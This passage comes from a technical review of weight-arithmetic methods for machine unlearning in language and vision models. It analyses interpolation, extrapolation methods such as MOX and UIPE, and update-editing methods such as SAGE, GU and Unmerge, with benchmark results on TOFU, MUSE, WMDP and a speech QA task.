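The type of network probably matters too. Shi and Wang also tested a straight-line method, subtracting task vectors learned from the forget set. When the forget set was a random 10 per cent of the images, the average gap was 1.0 for a pretrained vision transformer on ImageNet-100, 6.1 for PreResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, and 24.3 for VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet. When the forget set was a whole class, the gaps were 0.8, 45.7 and 48.7. This matches the earlier evidence that pretrained networks respond more predictably to weight arithmetic.

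That comparison mixes several causes, though. The datasets differ, and the two convolutional networks had fitted their training images almost perfectly, which also makes a reversed direction unreliable. The comparison concerns reversed directions, so it does not show what would happen when interpolating between the original transformer and a model that an unlearning run had pushed too far.

The effect of distance from the original weights is harder to assess. A larger update is more likely to leave the region where a smooth approximation holds, so a language model that gradient ascent has ruined should be hard to interpolate with. But interpolating with such a model produced a good mixture on the 1 per cent forget set and a poor one on the 5 per cent set. Distance alone is unlikely to decide the outcome if the direction of the update differs between runs.

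### Merging two unlearned models

Interpolation can also combine two unlearned models instead of starting from the original. The ZJUKLAB team's entry to SemEval-2025, a set of shared tasks for language-processing systems, merged a model that had forgotten too much with one that had forgotten too little. The desired amount of forgetting lies between the two, so neither training run has to stop at exactly the right time.

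The second-order approximation also suggests a benefit from averaging the updates of two runs. Suppose the runs produce equal forgetting and equal damage D, but their updates harm the retain set in unrelated ways, so that the curvature term linking them is zero. If the retain loss has no slope at the original weights, averaging the updates keeps the full first-order forgetting and reduces the damage to D/2. Scaling one update down to the same damage would keep only about 71 per cent of its forgetting. The benefit disappears if the two runs produce the same update, because averaging then changes nothing.

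Merging two models can also produce an average that is worse than either one if the straight line between them crosses a region of high loss. Cheng and Amiri (2025), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, use connecting paths to assess whether different unlearning methods reach solutions that work in similar ways inside the network, as Shi and Wang describe. Two models can have the same forget and retain scores but work differently inside, so matching scores are not enough to show that their average will work.

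## Scaling the update up: extrapolation beyond the trained models

Interpolation helps when an unlearning run has gone too far. If a run stopped too early, every model between its endpoint and the original has probably forgotten even less, so the developer has to extrapolate past the endpoint. Two methods do this. MOX (model extrapolation), from Huang and colleagues, moves the weights away from those of a model that has memorized the forget set. UIPE (unlearning improvement via parameter extrapolation) scales up the update from a finished unlearning run.

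### Memorize the forget set, then step away

MOX works as follows.

1. Copy the original model and fine-tune the copy on the forget set with ordinary gradient descent, so that it memorizes the text more thoroughly.
2. During the same run, penalize the copy for changing its predictions on the retain set. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every next token the same probability and grows as they differ.
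3. Choose a scale α and compute (1 + α)θ₀ − αθ_mem, where θ_mem is the weights of the memorizing copy.

The formula equals θ₀ + α(θ₀ − θ_mem), which uses the reversed direction from the first section. If a weight is 0.30 in the original model and 0.32 in the memorizing one, α = 4 gives 5 × 0.30 − 4 × 0.32 = 0.22.

The penalty acts on the memorizing model, which the developer then discards, but the second-order expansion suggests why it also protects the extrapolated model. The divergence is zero at the original weights and can't be negative, so its gradient there is zero. For a small update u, the divergence is roughly ½uᵀFu, where F is its Hessian at the original weights, and this is the same for u and −u. So if adding a small update barely changes retain-set predictions, subtracting it barely changes them either. The protection weakens as the update is scaled up, because the approximate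 divergence grows with the square of the scale. At scale 4, it is 16 times that of the memorizing model.

Huang and colleagues' main argument for the method is that it is stable, because it avoids gradient ascent's unbounded loss. They give an informal proof that a model trained to memorize varied text cannot collapse into giving nearly the same output everywhere, under assumptions that guarantee gradient descent reaches the lowest possible loss. The proof covers only this memorizing model, at scale −1, whereas the deployed model would be at a positive scale.

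With Llama-2-7B, the memorizing run and an NPO run each take 43 trillion floating-point operations per training example. The extrapolation takes 21 billion operations in total, or three for each of the 7 billion weights. Computing models at five scales took 4.7 seconds. MOX needs memory for three copies of the weights, compared with two for NPO, but the subtraction can run on the CPU.

Huang and colleagues also compared the direction of memorization with that of unlearning. They took the weight changes from a memorizing run and an NPO run, scaled both to length 1, and computed the cosine of the angle between them. The two changes were almost opposite, so MOX moves the weights in nearly the same direction as NPO. (They report that the MOX update is almost opposite to the memorizing update as well, but for plain MOX the formula guarantees this.)

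If the directions are so similar, it is surprising that the resulting models differ so much. On MUSE News, NPO without a retain term reduced utility to zero, while MOX at scale 4 kept it at 54.9. NPO may have moved the weights much further, or the small difference in direction may matter. Even with a cosine of 0.95, the part of one update perpendicular to the other would be 31 per cent of its length, which could be enough for one update to damage retained knowledge while the other spares it. Comparing the two methods at equal distances from the original weights would help to distinguish these explanations.

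### Results at five scales

Huang and colleagues trained for ten epochs and evaluated MOX at scales of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B on MUSE News. The momentum version combines extrapolations from successive points in the memorizing run, and the targeted version uses the reply "I don't know the answer" as target data.

| Model | Verbatim memorization | Knowledge memorization | Utility | Privacy leakage |
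|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| MOX, scale 0.5 | 36.5 | 38.6 | 56.2 | −93.1 |
| MOX, scale 1 | 27.7 | 29.4 | 55.6 | −58.8 |
| MOX, scale 2 | 18.2 | 19.8 | 55.2 | −32.0 |
| MOX, scale 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 54.9 | −19.8 |
| MOX, scale 8 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 49.5 | 35.8 |
| MOX, momentum | 0.2 | 0.8 | 54.8 | −18.4 |
| MOX, targeted | 0.2 | 1.5 | 53.6 | 26.0 |
| Task vector, scale 1 | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 | −99.8 |
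| *Retrained model* | *20.8* | *33.1* | *55.0* | *0.0* |

Memorization falls with each increase in scale, and utility barely changes before scale 8. Privacy leakage improves more slowly. At scale 4, the model reproduces almost none of the forget-set text, but the membership attack still rates the passages as too familiar. At scale 8, it rates them as too unfamiliar. Huang and colleagues conclude that a suitable scale avoids privacy leakage, but leakage is not within the accepted 5 points of zero at any of the five scales. The other scores also match the retrained model's at smaller scales than privacy leakage does.

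On TOFU, also with Llama-2-7B, forget quality peaked at 0.0625 at scale 4 and fell to 0.0319 at scale 8. These p-values lie on either side of the conventional 0.05 threshold, but by the usual formula for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, the largest gap between the unlearned and retrained models' distributions is only about 9 per cent wider at scale 8 than at scale 4. Both p-values are far below the retrained model's score of 1.

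TOFU's model utility rose up to scale 4 even though ROUGE-L on the retain set fell. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores, so the lowest score has the most influence. The nine scores Huang and colleagues report for one version of MOX have a harmonic mean of 0.636. If retain ROUGE-L then fell from 0.87 to 0.82, while the probability of a right answer rose from 0.49 to 0.51 for real authors and from 0.46 to 0.48 for world facts, utility would rise to 0.641. A sweep that recorded only model utility would therefore miss that the model was gradually losing knowledge it should keep about the fictitious authors.

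The comparison with other methods favours MOX in one respect, because Huang and colleagues tested MOX at five scales but evaluated every run only at its last epoch. Their plots for the 5 per cent forget set show that the forget quality of gradient ascent and gradient difference rises and then collapses, so these baselines could have scored higher at an earlier epoch. An ablation on TOFU suggests a smaller advantage for MOX, which scored 0.40 for ROUGE-L on the forget set and 0.87 on the retain set, compared with 0.42 and 0.85 for gradient ascent.

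MOX seems easier to tune than gradient ascent and NPO. When Huang and colleagues varied the weight on the unlearning term in those two methods from 1 to 5, performance changed drastically. MOX's performance changed much less across its range of scales. This agrees with the linear analysis by Zhao and colleagues, in which scaling a finished update changes predictions steadily, while a small increase in the forget weight can change them abruptly. The comparison is only qualitative, because a forget weight of 5 is not equivalent to a scale of 5.

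### A larger scale does not explain the gain over task vectors

Huang and colleagues attribute MOX's advantage over task vectors to its stronger extrapolation. The task-vector baseline comes from Lee and colleagues, who fine-tuned the original model on the forget set alone and subtracted the weight change at a fixed scale of 1. The baseline's four scores are identical in the two papers, so Huang and colleagues probably copied them instead of rerunning the method.

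At scale 1, MOX uses the same formula as the task vector baseline, but its verbatim memorization is 27.7, compared with 57.2 for the baseline. Even at scale 0.5, it is only 36.5. Scale therefore cannot fully explain the difference, and the two memorizing runs must have produced different updates.

The most obvious difference between the runs is the penalty on retain-set predictions. It could help by making the model store the forget-set articles without changing how it handles other articles, so that the reversed update doesn't change this either. The training settings were otherwise similar. Both runs lasted ten epochs with a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 0.00001, although Huang and colleagues raised the rate gradually at the start and then reduced it, while the baseline kept it constant. Their schedule takes smaller steps on average, so it probably doesn't explain why MOX forgets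 more.

But the ablation on TOFU casts doubt on the penalty as an explanation. Without the penalty, MOX is plain reversal with a freely chosen scale. Removing the penalty changed ROUGE-L only from 0.40 to 0.43 on the forget set and from 0.87 to 0.86 on the retain set. If the penalty matters so little on TOFU, it may not account for a gap of almost 30 points on MUSE News. The two sets of text are very different, though, and MOX may have benefited from an implementation detail that neither paper tested.

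Results from another method also give some support to the view that the baseline's scale was too small. Lee and colleagues tested Who's Harry Potter, which uses a memorizing model trained in the same way but subtracts its output probabilities instead of its weights. It reduced verbatim memorization on the news data to 19.7, but also reduced utility to 28.3. The memorizing model must therefore have differed from the original in a way that was useful for unlearning, even though subtracting its weight change at scale 1 had almost no effect. A larger scale might have worked better.

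An adjustable scale is not new to task arithmetic either. Ilharco and colleagues chose the scale of every task vector by testing it on other data, and Lee and colleagues simplified the method by fixing the scale. Running both kinds of memorizing training with the same code, then evaluating each update at all five scales, would show how much of MOX's gain comes from the penalty and how much from the scale.

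### How late the damage comes

When the retain slope is zero, the second-order expansion predicts that damage grows with the square of the scale. MOX lost 5.7 points of utility on MUSE News at scale 8, so the predicted loss is 1.4 points at scale 4 and 0.4 at scale 2. The observed loss was 0.3 points at scale 4 and zero at scale 2, and utility was slightly above its original level at scales 0.5 and 1.

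The retain loss can fall slightly at first as the update is scaled up from zero, which would explain some of this. A curve with a linear gain and a quadratic loss, fitted to the results at scales 4 and 8, predicts a gain of 0.4 points at scale 1, which is what Huang and colleagues observed. The curve is less accurate at scale 0.5, where it predicts a gain of 0.2 and the observed change was 1.0, and at scale 2, where it predicts a gain of 0.5 and the observed change was zero. Differences this small could easily be noise.

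The utility score is also ROUGE-L, not a loss, so the retain loss may have been growing quadratically throughout. The nearly constant utility up to scale 4 shows that the answers stayed about as good, but the model may have become less confident in them. Recording the retain loss at each scale would show damage earlier.

### Stretching a finished unlearning run

After a model has unlearned a fact, it may still be able to infer it from related facts. *UIPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient called John. A model that has unlearned John's diabetes can still infer the diagnosis if it retains the facts that he takes insulin and that insulin treats diabetes. The paper's method tries to remove such related facts without needing a list of them.

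Wang and colleagues tested whether related facts interfere with unlearning by generating 12 fictional people with 10 attributes each. For every attribute, they wrote a target question and a related question whose answer should let the model infer the target. In one pair, the answers are that John has asthma and that he uses a steroid inhaler. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B-chat on both kinds of question and another on the targets alone, then used gradient ascent to remove the targets from both copies. The copy trained on the related facts forgot the targets less well and lost more utility.

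Inference is one explanation, but the first copy had also trained on twice as many facts about the same people, which could have made its memory of them harder to remove. A better control would have added an equal number of facts from which the model could not infer the targets. The pairs are also uneven. In one, the model is supposed to infer that John lives in a suburban townhouse from his home's good air quality and small yard.

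In the paper's first preprint, Wang and colleagues added a third model, which learned both sets and then unlearned both. It forgot the targets much better than the model that unlearned only the targets, with similar utility. This result fits their hypothesis, but the third model's unlearning also applied gradient ascent to twice as much text about each person.

### The projection argument

UIPE relies on the overlap between the gradients of related facts. Let g be the gradient for a target fact, g′ the gradient for another fact, and R the cosine of the angle between them. If the unlearning update d points along g, its component along g′ has length ‖d‖R. Removing the target therefore also moves the weights some way towards removing the other fact, and the distance is greater when the gradients are more similar. (The paper's equation for the gradient-ascent step has a sign that would make the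 target more likely, but the geometry is the same.)

Wang and colleagues write the extrapolated model as the original weights plus (1 + α) times the update. Their α is only the extra length, so α = 0.4 corresponds to a scale of 1.4 here, where the unlearned model is at scale 1. The update's component along g′ grows in proportion to the scale. If the update has length 1, the component for a related fact with R = 0.6 rises from 0.6 at scale 1 to 0.84 at scale 1.4. For a fact with R = 0.1, it rises from 0.10 to 0.14.

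Wang and colleagues argue that more gradient ascent cannot achieve the same effect as extrapolation, even with a higher learning rate. Once the model has forgotten the target, the target's gradient no longer points to where the model stored that knowledge, so further steps no longer reach the related facts, while extrapolation keeps using the earlier direction.

The projection argument treats the update as a single gradient step, but the actual update is the sum of the steps in a run of up to five epochs. The argument also assumes that the gradients of the related facts stay roughly the same along the line. If they change enough during training to make further gradient ascent useless, they may also have changed by the time the weights pass scale 1. Extrapolation may still work, but the argument does not establish how far.

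### UIPE on TOFU and WMDP

On TOFU, Wang and colleagues ran four unlearning methods for up to five epochs on Llama-2-7B-chat. For each method, they usually extrapolated from the epoch with the best forget quality, or from an earlier one if the model's utility had dropped sharply by then. Scales of 1.4 and 1.6 generally worked well on validation data.

They also varied the scale on the 1 per cent forget set. The table gives the change in forget quality relative to the model at scale 1, with one more epoch of ordinary unlearning for comparison. The third method is gradient ascent with a penalty for changing predictions on the retain set.

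| Method | One more epoch | Scale 1.2 | Scale 1.4 | Scale 1.6 | Scale 1.8 | Scale 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −0.40 | 0.07 | 0.17 | −0.31 | −0.31 | −0.31 |
| Gradient difference | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Penalized gradient ascent | −0.04 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| NPO | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

For every method, extrapolation at the best scale beat another epoch of training, but the best scale differed widely between methods. Plain gradient ascent improved up to 1.4 and was much worse at 1.6, probably because the model had forgotten too much. Penalized gradient ascent was still improving at 2, the largest scale tested, so no single default would suit both. Small differences in the table mean little, because the forget set has only 40 questions and the p-value moves in jumps.

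UIPE's gains shrank as the forget set grew. With penalized gradient ascent on the 1 per cent set, forget quality came close to 1 with little loss of utility. On the 5 and 10 per cent sets, UIPE preserved more utility than continued NPO training but did not exceed NPO's best forget quality. Wang and colleagues were more candid about the 10 per cent set in the preprint, where they reported that UIPE did not improve penalized gradient ascent and helped the other three methods only slightly. They attributed this to the quality of the underlying updates, because scaling an update does not correct a poor direction.

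For WMDP, they used Zephyr-7B-beta and measured utility as accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. All figures are percentages.

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.5 | 41.0 | 58.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 45.8 | 20.2 | 54.5 |
| Gradient ascent, extrapolated | 24.6 | 10.8 | 53.4 |
| Gradient difference | 61.7 | 35.6 | 58.1 |
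| Gradient difference, extrapolated | 61.4 | 30.4 | 57.6 |
| Penalized gradient ascent | 60.3 | 30.1 | 57.7 |
| Penalized gradient ascent, extrapolated | 60.0 | 27.5 | 57.8 |
| NPO | 61.2 | 35.2 | 57.8 |
| NPO, extrapolated | 59.5 | 34.4 | 57.5 |

The gradient-ascent run lowered biology accuracy by 16.7 points and MMLU by 4.4. Extrapolating its update lowered biology accuracy by another 21.2 points and MMLU by only 1.1. The extrapolation did much less damage per point of forgetting than the run itself, although the second-order expansion suggests that damage should grow faster than forgetting. Saturation, as in the example from the geometry section, may be the reason. The run could have brought many questions close to the point where the model's answer changes, and the extrapolation pushed them past it.

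Biology accuracy ended at chance for four-option questions, which is the right target when removing hazardous knowledge. Cyber accuracy ended at 10.8 per cent, far below chance. The model may have been avoiding right answers that it could still identify, or failing to give a usable answer. The unscaled gradient-ascent model was already below chance on the cyber questions, and extrapolating it lowered accuracy further.

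The other three methods had barely reduced biology accuracy before extrapolation. Extrapolating their updates changed it by less than 2 points, so UIPE did little to improve unlearning runs that had failed.

### Would useful related knowledge survive?

In the projection argument, the cosine R measures how similar two facts' gradients are, regardless of whether the developer wants to keep either fact. In the example of John, the inference depends on a private fact about his insulin and a general fact about what insulin treats. Removing either fact would block the inference, but the developer should remove only the private one. The argument gives no reason to expect the private fact's gradient to overlap more with the target's than the general fact's does.

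Increasing the scale does not make an update more selective either. In the numerical example above, going from scale 1 to scale 1.4 increases both components by 40 per cent, so the component along the related fact is still six times the component along the less related one. To first order, the update's direction alone determines which facts it affects most, because scaling multiplies its effect on every fact by the same factor.

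Wang and colleagues checked that removing the targets affects related facts more than removing unrelated text does. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on the targets, the related facts and a third set about fictional places such as a sky city. Unlearning the targets reduced ROUGE-L on the related facts much more than unlearning the third set did. But the targets and related facts share names and both concern individual people, unlike the third set. Those similarities, rather than any logical connection, could explain the result. Harmless facts about the same 12 people, from which the model could not infer the targets, would have been a more informative comparison.

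The utility tests do not resolve this question. When gradient ascent stopped improving after eight epochs, extrapolating its update lowered scores on both the targets and the related facts, and slightly lowered the score on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions. For the TOFU models, average accuracy on school mathematics and science questions changed by no more than 0.3 points, but these subjects have little to do with fictional people, so under the projection argument, accuracy on them should be safe anyway. MMLU includes subjects close to those in WMDP, but the paper reports only the overall average, which losses in biology or computer security would barely change.

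A retain set is the direct way to protect particular related facts. Huang and colleagues tested this on an intended case of extreme overlap, splitting TOFU's retain set into 10 per cent to forget and 90 per cent to retain. MOX scored 0.45 for ROUGE-L on the forgotten part and 0.95 on the retained part, compared with 0.49 and 0.88 for gradient ascent. But the developer must collect examples of what the model should keep, and UIPE is meant to avoid that kind of work for the facts to be removed.

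### Private and harmless facts about the same people

A recent speech experiment comes closer to the missing test. In *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models*, Liu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which accepts spoken questions, on facts about roughly 800 fictitious people. 1,000 question-answer pairs covered private details, such as phone numbers and salaries, and another 1,000 covered the same people's harmless preferences, such as hobbies and favourite foods. Liu tested the model with synthetic voices not used in training and used Llama-3-70B to judge whether each answer contained the right fact.

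The unlearning direction comes from a model that predates the forget data, as in Model State Arithmetic. Liu fine-tuned the base model on the private answers alone, then subtracted a multiple of the resulting weight change from the model that had learned both sets. Because the direction is reversed, every positive scale is extrapolation. The table shows the results, as percentages, for models fine-tuned for 20 and 40 epochs.

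| Scale | Private answers leaked, 20 epochs | Harmless answers correct, 20 epochs | Private answers leaked, 40 epochs | Harmless answers correct, 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5 | 63.1 | 49.4 | 65.3 |
| 0.1 | 16.8 | 63.2 | 43.4 | 63.3 |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 59.7 | 24.3 | 59.9 |
| 0.3 | 6.8 | 52.1 | 8.5 | 50.4 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 40.3 | 3.3 | 42.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 28.4 | 1.2 | 27.7 |
| *Retrained model* | *0.3* | *65.4* | *0.7* | *70.4* |

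Removing nearly all the private answers also removed more than half of the model's knowledge of harmless facts. This fits Liu's finding that the base language model's internal representations of the two kinds of question overlapped heavily. The task vector probably includes what the model learned about answering any question about these people, so subtracting it weakens that ability too.

The damage here follows the quadratic rule closely, unlike in the MOX sweep. In the 40-epoch model, accuracy on harmless questions fell by 2.0, 5.4, 14.9, 23.1 and 37.6 points as the scale rose from 0.1 to 0.5. A loss of 150 times the square of the scale would be 1.5, 6.0, 13.5, 24.0 and 37.5 points. Leakage fell fastest between scales 0.1 and 0.3 and then levelled off, so removing the last few points of leakage did far more damage to harmless knowledge than removing the first few.

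Liu fine-tuned with LoRA and describes subtracting the new weights from "the LoRA attention matrices". If this means subtracting each of LoRA's two thin matrices separately, their product gains an extra term that grows with the square of the scale. The sweep would then follow a curve instead of a straight line, which could cause some of the quadratic damage.

Gradient ascent did better than task arithmetic in this experiment. On the 40-epoch model, it reduced leakage to 9.7 per cent and kept 62.1 per cent of harmless answers correct, whereas task arithmetic at scale 0.3 left 8.5 per cent leakage and 50.4 per cent correct. Private and harmless facts about the same people can therefore be separated to some extent, but reversing the weight update separates them poorly. A broad benchmark of speech and audio understanding would not have revealed this problem, because at scale 0.5 the 40-epoch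 model's accuracy on it fell only from 61.2 to 58.0 per cent, close to the retrained model's 58.7.

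## Changing the direction before scaling it

A larger scale multiplies the useful and harmful parts of an update equally. A developer can reduce the damage to retained knowledge by first removing some of the harmful part, then raising the scale to make up for any reduction in forgetting.

### A projection in two dimensions

Suppose one unit of a network computes a weighted sum of two inputs. The inputs are (1, 0) on retained text and (0.6, 0.8) on forget-set text. An unlearning run changes the unit's weights by (−0.6, −0.8). This lowers its output by 1 on forget-set text, as intended, but also by 0.6 on retained text.

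All the damage comes from the first entry of the update, because retained text has no second input. Setting that entry to zero is a projection that removes the update's component along the retained inputs and keeps the perpendicular part. The table also shows a milder edit that shrinks the first entry to a fifth of its size.

| Update | Change on forget text | Change on retained text | Scale that restores a forget change of −1 | Change on retained text at that scale |
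|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (−0.6, −0.8) | −1.00 | −0.60 | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| Shrunk (−0.12, −0.8) | −0.71 | −0.12 | 1.40 | −0.17 |
| Projected (0, −0.8) | −0.64 | 0 | 1.56 | 0 |

The benefit depends on the angle φ between the forget and retained inputs. If the update points directly away from the forget input, as it does here, projection keeps a fraction sin²φ of the forgetting, and the developer has to scale the projected update by 1/sin²φ to restore the full amount. With forget inputs of (0.96, 0.28), which are much closer to the retained ones, 8 per cent of the forgetting would remain and the scale would have to be about 13.

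Such a large scale also magnifies any error in the estimate of the retained inputs. Suppose one retained passage gives the unit the input (1, 0.1). The projected and rescaled update then changes the unit's output by −0.13 in the first case and by −0.36 in the second.

### SAGE: shrinking the response to retained text

In a real layer, retained inputs point in so many directions that removing all of them could leave almost nothing of the update. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, shrink the update along these directions instead, by more where the retained inputs are stronger. Their method edits the weight change from a finished unlearning run:

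1. Subtract the original weights from the unlearned ones, and keep only the changes to the attention and feed-forward weight matrices.
2. Run 128 retain examples through the model and record the inputs to each matrix, with one row per token. Call this table X.
3. Use a singular value decomposition to find the main directions of X, and keep enough of them to account for 90 per cent of its total squared size.
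4. Multiply the update's component along each of these directions by 1/(1 + λσ²), where σ is the direction's singular value and λ is a positive constant, usually 5.
5. Multiply the edited update by a scale α, chosen by grid search on a separate sample of forget data to match the original run's forgetting.

The formula in the fourth step gives the matrix T that minimizes ‖T − Δ‖² + λ‖XT‖², where Δ is the original change to a matrix and X is limited to its main directions. The first term keeps the new update close to the old one, and the second penalizes changes to the layer's outputs on retained text. T keeps a fifth of Δ's component along a direction with λσ² = 4, as in the middle row of the table above.

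If XT were exactly zero in every layer, the model's outputs on those retain examples would stay the same at any scale. The first layer would give the same outputs as before, so the next layer would receive the same inputs, and so on through the network. SAGE only reduces XT, so some response remains and grows with α. This protection does not extend to text unlike the 128 examples.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on TOFU with six unlearning methods, three Llama-3 models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and all three forget sets. On average, extraction strength rose from 0.59 to 0.74 on the retain set and stayed at about 0.12 on the forget set. The retain score fell slightly in three cases with RMU, where it was already close to the original model's.

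Privacy improved much less. The average size of the leakage score fell from 68 to 64, which is still far outside the 5-point band around zero. In some cases the edit made a good result worse. On the 1B model with the largest forget set, the edit raised NPO's leakage from 2.0 to 14.1.

### What happens when SAGE's update is scaled

Zhang and colleagues evaluated five scales on the 1B model with the 10 per cent forget set. These are the results for WGA, a weighted form of gradient ascent. Leakage is the absolute value of the score, so it does not show whether the model forgot too much or too little.

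| Model | Extraction strength, retain set | Extraction strength, forget set | Privacy leakage | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.736 | 0.712 | 99.5 | 0.598 |
| WGA, unedited | 0.627 | 0.033 | 60.7 | 0.590 |
| Edited, scale 0.8 | 0.781 | 0.046 | 5.2 | 0.602 |
| Edited, scale 1 | 0.769 | 0.037 | 38.1 | 0.601 |
| Edited, scale 1.5 | 0.746 | 0.033 | 58.1 | 0.601 |
| Edited, scale 3 | 0.649 | 0.033 | 55.6 | 0.596 |
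| Edited, scale 6 | 0.389 | 0.033 | 54.5 | 0.553 |
| *Model never trained on TOFU* | *0.055* | *0.055* | *10.4* | *0.281* |

In this case, the edited update preserves more of the retain set at scale 3 than the unedited one does at scale 1. But scaling past 1.5 brings no benefit, because the forget score stops falling there.

The smallest scale gives the best model on nearly every measure. Its forget score is closest to that of a model that never saw the fictitious authors, and its leakage is almost within the accepted band. The main experiments used a larger scale, and their retain score of 0.734 lies between the retain scores at scales of 1.5 and 3. Matching the original run's forgetting reproduced its over-forgetting, and with it most of the privacy leakage.

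With RMU, the edit made almost no difference on this split. The retain score was 0.707 before the edit and 0.709 after it at scale 1. Scaling up the edited update lowered the score to 0.591 at scale 3 and 0.370 at scale 6. The paper does not report results for either unedited update across a range of scales, so it does not show how much further a developer could scale an edited update before it did the same damage as an unedited one.

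The other ablations suggest that the shrinking step causes WGA's improvement. Setting λ to zero, which turns shrinking off, gave a retain score of 0.629, almost the same as the unedited run's. A λ of only 0.01 raised it to 0.722, and larger values added little. Sixteen retain examples were enough to reach 0.713. Keeping every direction of X instead of the main ones lowered WGA's score to 0.607 but gave RMU its best result, 0.726, so the 90 per cent cutoff does not suit every update.

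The edit sometimes recovers a model that unlearning has ruined. On MUSE Books, gradient difference had reduced Llama-2-7B's ROUGE on retained questions to 0.05, and SAGE raised it to 0.61 without changing the forget score. On WMDP's cyber questions, a method called PDU had reduced Zephyr-7B's MMLU accuracy to 24 per cent, about chance level, and SAGE raised it only to 26 per cent.

The edit took about 9 minutes on the 3B model and used 8 gigabytes of GPU memory. The unlearning runs took 22 to 38 minutes and used more than 100 gigabytes. A developer can store the retained directions and reuse them for other updates to the same original model.

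### Projecting each training step

A developer who has not yet run unlearning can remove the harmful component from the update at every training step. In *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for this component in the gradients of the retain loss instead of the layers' inputs. They prove that a small update leaves the loss on every retain example unchanged to first order if and only if the update is perpendicular to all of those examples' gradients.

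An update perpendicular to the average retain gradient can still raise the loss on individual retain examples. Suppose two retain examples have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). An update of (1, −1) leaves their total loss unchanged to first order, but raises the loss on the first example and lowers it on the second.

At each step, Zhou and colleagues' method (GU) computes gradients for a small batch of retain data and subtracts the part of the forget gradient that lies in the span of those gradients. It then adds an ordinary retain gradient to repair existing damage. They prove that the projected forget gradient gives the fastest first-order forgetting of any step of the same length that is safe for the batch. They measure length in a way that accounts for how optimizers such as Adam rescale each weight's gradient. A small batch rules out only a few directions among billions, so the proof does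 not cover retain examples outside the batch.

The guarantee also holds only near the current weights. Suppose a model starts at (0, 0), the forget loss rises with w₁, and the retain loss changes by w₂ + w₁² from its starting value. The retain gradient at the start is (0, 1), so a step along (1, 0) does not change the retain loss to first order. But adding the whole vector (1, 0) raises the retain loss by 1, and adding twice that vector raises it by 4.

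A run that recomputes the projection after each small step does better. As w₁ grows, the safe direction turns downwards, and the weights follow the curve w₂ = −w₁² to (1, −1), where the retain loss equals its starting value. But scaling the finished update moves the weights along a straight line. At scale 2 they reach (2, −2), where the retain loss is 2 above its starting value. So projecting during training does not make the finished update safe to extrapolate.

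GU's main results are for models as trained, with the weight update at scale 1. Adding it to SimNPO improved extraction strength by up to 62 per cent on the forget set and 31 per cent on the retain set. On WMDP's cyber questions, it reduced accuracy by only 0.36 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues found that adding GU to WGA, NPO and DPO, another preference-based method, lowered the 1B model's retain score in eight of nine comparisons, including from 0.627 to 0.592 for WGA on the largest forget set. They did not test GU with SimNPO, and they were comparing it with their own method, so this is not a failed replication. Their results do suggest that GU's benefit depends on the unlearning loss. Applying SAGE to the GU-trained updates raised the retain score in eight of the nine cases, so projecting individual steps had left harmful components in the total update.

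### Unmerge: solving for a forget vector

*Unmerge* needs no unlearning run or fine-tune on the forget set. It starts from τ, the task vector of the training run that taught the model both sets. For a network trained from scratch, the starting weights count as zero. The method then finds the part of τ to subtract:

1. Run the forget and retain sets through the network and record each layer's inputs.
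2. Find a small number of directions that characterize the forget inputs, and do the same for the retain inputs. The forget directions are either the main directions of variation or the weights of simple classifiers trained to distinguish forget inputs from retain inputs.
3. Within the forget directions, solve for a vector that matches τ, has little effect on the retain directions, and is not too long.
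4. Subtract α times this vector from the trained weights.

The exact solution to the third step multiplies τ's component along each forget direction by 1/(1 + γ + λσ²), where γ penalizes length, λ penalizes effects on retained inputs, and σ is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the retain directions. With γ = 0.5 and λ = 5, τ keeps 67 per cent of its component along a direction that only the forget set uses, and 15 per cent along one that the forget and retain sets share completely. The image experiments instead stop an iterative solver after 100 steps, and this choice affects the result when the method uses the main directions of variation.

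An ablation gives the clearest evidence that a better direction improves the trade-off. It tested how well each version of the method made a ResNet-50 forget the five tree classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For each version, it swept the scale again and kept the best result. The score is the product of three factors, one each for the forget, retain and test images. Each factor is 1 minus the accuracy gap from a retrained model, so a retrained model scores 1.

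| Training and source of the forget directions | Best score without penalties | Best scale | Best score with penalties | Best scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, main directions of variation | 0.48 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.6 |
| Pretrained, classifiers for clusters of inputs | 0.62 | 1.5 | 0.97 | 2.4 |
| Pretrained, classifiers for classes | 0.81 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 2.4 |
| From scratch, main directions of variation | 0.46 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 1.25 |
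| From scratch, classifiers for clusters of inputs | 0.94 | 0.3 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| From scratch, classifiers for classes | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.4 |

The best scale rises in every row, but this is partly because the penalties shorten the vector. The higher scores are better evidence of improvement, since both versions used their best scale. Almost all the improvement comes from the penalty on retained inputs. Removing only the length penalty changed the scores by less than 0.02.

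On average over three groups of five classes, the best version for the pretrained network scored 0.985. With their scales also tuned, plain reversal scored 0.858 and NegMerge, which keeps only the changes that several fine-tunes agree on, scored 0.860. However, as with DAMP, blocking the forgotten classes from the network's output is enough to match retraining on this score.

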